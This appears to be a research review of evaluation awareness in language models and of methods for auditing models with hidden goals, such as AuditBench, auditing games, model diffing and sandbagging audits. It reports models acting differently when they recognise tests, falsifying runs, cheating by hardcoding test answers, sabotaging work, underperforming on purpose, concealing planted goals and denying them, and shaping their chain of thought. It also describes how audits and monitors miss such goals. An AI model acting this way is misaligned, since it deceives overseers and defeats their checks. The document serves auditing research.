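Apollo Research read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought during tests for deception and sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting reported, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found, including the 17 falsified runs in 10,000, substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

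Models show less awareness of being tested when the tests are more realistic. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This difference remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test, but the models may have recognised other tests without mentioning it.

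Models may often recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activations alone suggested awareness of a test in 6.5% of conversation turns, the text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. An auditor who saw only the text would have caught about one in seven of the turns with signs of awareness. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

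Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to follow arbitrary rules there, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hides anything by choice, but it makes a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it less reassuring.

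#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' ability to recognize tests has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that recognizing tests had made it look better behaved than it was.

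In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

Measurements of a model's ability can also be distorted if the model recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

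Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the system card, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the other results for the effect of test awareness.

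A paired input test can estimate how a change to the input affects a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, with and without this opening line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

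The wording of such a line matters. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The line that peralice added announces a benchmark and also hints that the benchmark measures behaviour. The lender's auditor could separate the effects by running each case with no announcement, with an announcement of a test, and with an announcement of a test of fairness between insurers.

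Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. So an auditor can't assume that a model will always look better when it recognizes a test. AISI similarly cautions that Astra's simulated attacks would exaggerate the danger if the model attacks only when it correctly identifies the targets as fake. But AISI notes that other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before real security incidents.

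Even a well-designed paired test may underestimate the effect, because the model may also suspect a test in the version without the extra line. Suppose a model cheats 40% of the time when it believes the task is real and 5% when it believes it is in a test. If it suspects a test in half of the cases without the line, it cheats in 22.5% of all cases without the line. The auditor then measures an effect of 17.5 percentage points instead of 35.

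Records of real usage avoid much of this problem, because real cases are less likely than invented ones to have made the agent suspect a test. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't obtain such records because users' conversations are private, but the lender holds the records of its own agent's work.

### Whether proxy audits are good practice for finding goals

The argument for practising on proxies is that auditors can check their methods against known answers. They learn to write a specification, include neutral edits and calculate what a negative result rules out, all of which they need when looking for goals. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues even found influences that nobody had named in advance and that were mostly missing from the models' reasoning.

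In a harder version of the exercise, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show in many responses, but others, such as secret loyalty to a country, may show only in particular contexts.

Sceptics reply that a static, known feature is a poor substitute for a goal that a model conceals. FAR.AI's researchers argue that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its outputs may contain no evidence of the goal. They built a model that used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. It denied having a hidden goal, even when told that confessing would save it from decommissioning, and admitted the goal only when given a password.

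That example supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Interviewing the model would fail because of its denials, but an auditor could have found the odd word without the password by comparing word counts in its answers on physics and on other subjects. The insurance agent could be detected in a similar way, because it can't help K without recommending K to real applicants.

The sceptics' case is much stronger when a model can wait to act on a hidden goal. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a model that treats every situation as a possible test and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use. Then p would be zero in the auditor's queries, so no number of queries would be enough. Very broad testing might help if the auditor could also rule out the model recognising the tests, but FAR.AI's researchers note that the testing would have to cover every high-risk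 situation. Brazilek and Ornament instead suggest, as a proposal for discussion, making real deployments look more like tests, so that such a model could never be sure it was in real use.

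## What audits of models with planted goals have found

Researchers measure how good auditors are by running auditing games, in which one team plants a goal in a model and another team tries to discover it. An audit of a commercial model can't measure this, because nobody knows what the auditors missed.

### One hidden goal and four teams

Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

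The team that failed was in much the same position as the lender, but one failure is weak evidence that limited access was the cause. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. The comparison also doesn't show how much of any advantage came from the weights and how much from the training data.

Unlike people, AI systems can replay a game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator found the same goal in 13% of runs. It could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data, but it tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success, and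 the lender has neither. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the rates may overstate its ability.

A model's habits are easier to discover than the goal behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a public replica of the model from the game, which had 52 habits. They attached an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. Across 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. Its answers never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

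A list of the model's habits might be enough for the lender, because an unexplained preference for insurer K harms applicants whatever the reason. But a developer that wants to predict how a model will behave in new situations needs to know its goal.

### How AuditBench works

A single planted goal can't show which auditing methods work in general, so AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally.

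Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, making 56 models in total. Half learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it, such as reports of fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before training against confession, models that had learned from transcripts confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51%. One kind of training gave the models examples of answers that revealed nothing. A stronger kind also penalised the original confessions, and cut the rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

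The investigator was a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses described that behaviour. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

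### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | What the vendor must allow | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator sends messages and sets standing instructions | Ordinary chat access | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | The model continues a piece of plain text | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | The model writes the user's message instead of its own | Control over the markers that separate speakers | 53.2% |
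| Prefilling, in batches | The investigator writes the first words of the answer and the model continues | Answers that begin with the investigator's words | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one input at a time | As above | As above | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri, an automated tester | The investigator reads reports of 50 test conversations | Ordinary chat access | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's activations towards honesty | Full weights | 22.3% |

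In the batched versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the investigator sees all the results at once. Without batching, the same tools were no better than chat.

Most of the improvement came from the models that had learned from documents. Batched text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of those models, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models that had learned from transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour writes similar documents when it continues plain text, so the investigator is partly reading the training data. A vendor's model may never have been trained on a document that describes its hidden goal.

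User sampling can also reveal what a model learned from. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, but when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then used ordinary chat to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, which is essentially a paired input test. With user sampling, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

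The hardest models to audit were trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time, averaged across tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Five of the tools needed the model's weights. Among models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, and left it at about 34% for models that had learned from transcripts. Among models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points. On average, an investigator with one of these tools did about as well as one with only chat.

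Some internal tools helped a lot in particular cases, but black-box tools could help as much. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8 by showing features related to AI governance. Activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, and two of the batched black-box tools raised it to 15.

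### Why useful evidence often did not help

The investigator often didn't use its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered the unbatched version. It also wasted prefilling on opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Batching helped by doing this work for the investigator.

Other tools misled investigators. Petri's reports came from 106 standard scenarios, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators that read the reports questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test suspicions from the reports, such as self-preservation. They got better at detecting models that defer to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at detecting models preoccupied with animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). Honesty steering hurt the investigations more, because the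 steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

The investigator sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about input and output formats in programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's reports described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

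A person can correct some of these errors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic and two of which were harmless. An automated auditor identified only one saboteur in its overall report. It had flagged the sabotage almost every time in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

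The sabotaging models weren't trained to hide what they did, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch a concealed goal. But it suggests that a lender should read the worst-scoring transcripts instead of relying on averages.

### What an ordinary customer can still do

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling count as black-box tools because they work without the model's weights, but many customers couldn't use them. The vendor of a finished product, such as the lender's insurance agent, may accept only chat messages and add its own formatting, which rules out all three. The lender might also be unable to change the standing instructions.

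That leaves ordinary chat, which succeeded 35.5% of the time. A determined customer could probably do better, because the investigator was a small model from 2025 with a limited budget. The researchers also didn't test a batched version of ordinary chat, in which a second model writes a hundred messages at a time. Any customer who can send messages automatically could try this.

Success also varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached, because these appear in ordinary answers. A behaviour that depended on who was asking was much harder to find. It would therefore be fairly easy to detect an insurance agent that favoured K in every conversation, but not one that favoured K only after a bereavement.

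Customers who can fine-tune the vendor's model have another option. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it in some hidden context:

1. Write a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, without the context that might trigger it.
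2. Train the model on them briefly, but adjust only a small random share of the weights available for fine-tuning, usually 3% to 25%.
3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behaviour, compared with a version in which all those weights could change.
4. Repeat with behaviours that the model shouldn't have, or with a similar model that shouldn't have this one.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With only 5% of its weights adjusted, it showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as with all of them adjusted. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search for prompts had failed to find. The result is more persuasive because nobody had planted the false claims about code.

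The auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the situation that brings it out. The lender wouldn't have to think of bereavement, for example, and could train on examples of an agent that openly pushes K. But vendors would need to modify their fine-tuning services to support the test, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Comparing the model with a reference

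An auditor can also narrow the search by comparing the suspect model with a similar one that should lack the hidden goal. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests two ways of doing this on AuditBench.

The black-box method, adversarial decoding, compares how likely each model is to produce each possible next token and amplifies the differences. Suppose that, at some point in an answer, the reference model gives K's name a probability of 0.01% and the suspect model gives it 0.5%. Someone reading the suspect model's answers would see the name there about once in 200 and might not find it suspicious. The comparison makes the name stand out because it is 50 times as likely as in the reference model.

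The white-box method subtracts one model's weights from the other's and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models that learned from documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those that learned from transcripts. Adversarial decoding performed about as well, and it also worked without the original model by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. The lender would still need token probabilities, which its vendor may not provide.

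Some methods of comparing models need only their finished answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 prompts from real users to pairs of models. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped the recurring differences. This method exposed a model trained to give risky financial advice, although the harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of new test cases. It missed a model trained to assume that the user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. It also revealed undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

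The lender could run this comparison on saved applications whenever the vendor updates the insurance agent. The comparison might reveal a new preference for K but would miss a preference that both versions share. Comparing the agent with another vendor's product would avoid that problem, but the lender would then have to sort through many harmless differences.

### How much a hint is worth

Most of these methods work better if the auditor has some idea of where to look. The language-model audits in *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* needed hints even though the auditors could use white-box methods and compare the model with a clean one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected almost nothing until the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

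The lender already has such a hint, because only a few parties could gain from the insurance agent's recommendations. If the lender deals with eight insurers, it can test each one by swapping names on quotes. Detecting a 3-point effect at the lender's usual error rates would take about 2,400 pairs per insurer. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone the model might favour.

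Training data can also supply the hint. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used only a fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data to build an adapter that makes the model describe its hidden behaviour. The adapter detected all seven planted behaviours in their tests, while introspection adapters missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviours in their place. A vendor that won't release its training data could run such a tool itself and share the results.

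### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges gradually may be spread more widely. The experiments with harmless habits showed that the training method alone can change how much auditors can learn from internal tools.

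Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than ones that arise by accident. The AuditBench models were specifically trained to deny what they do. If the insurance agent favours K only because K appeared often in its training data, it has not been trained to conceal this and might disclose the preference when the lender asks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability on tests. The auditors classified one of the five correctly using questions and probes, and two of the five when they could also retrain the models. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in their chain of thought. A model that developed the strategy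 by itself might reveal it there, but might also adapt to resist the auditors.

Some of these methods work outside artificial examples, since they have found behaviours that nobody planted, such as Qwen's false claims about running code. But these behaviours are habits, and there is no sign that the models were concealing a goal. Treutlein and colleagues also don't study a saboteur that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over, which they leave for future work. We therefore can't treat 35.5%, or any other rate from these games, as the chance of catching a real hidden goal.

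### The case for internal methods

The main argument for investing in methods that examine a model's internals is that its outputs may reveal nothing until it is too late. The game that Marks and colleagues ran gives this some support, since interpretability tools helped the later AI investigators win.

Tools that work on a model's internals are also improving quickly. Honesty steering lowered the investigator's success on AuditBench, partly because it led models to make false confessions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) introduced versions of steering that adjust only the tokens whose activations look dishonest. Its honesty steering doubled the rate at which auditors discovered hidden behaviours on AuditBench.

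Introspection adapters reached 59% on the same benchmark. Shenoy and colleagues reported that this was 6 points above the next-best tool, but it is only 1 point above the 58.0% that batched text completion achieves in the current version of AuditBench. The adapter requires the model's weights and about 600 training models with known behaviours, all derived from the same original model. On the deliberately underperforming models that Taylor's auditors had failed to detect, it gave a weak signal, reporting underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour.

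Sceptics can reply that AuditBench should have favoured internal tools, because its training against confession used questions and prefilled answers. That training targeted black-box methods and did nothing specifically to disguise the activations. Internal tools still did no better than good prompting, and most of them also added little on the *Pando* and medical models. Deeper access doesn't always help either. When Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to detect lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little. More access sometimes made the results worse on kinds of lie that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

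The reply is convincing about the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tested, but less so about internal methods in general. Honesty steering went from harmful to very useful, which shows how much the results depend on details. AuditBench also can't test internal methods where they matter most, because all of its models show their behaviour when someone creates the right situation. Developers have good reason to keep funding these methods, but they should check that a new tool beats batched prompting on models trained in several different ways before relying on it.
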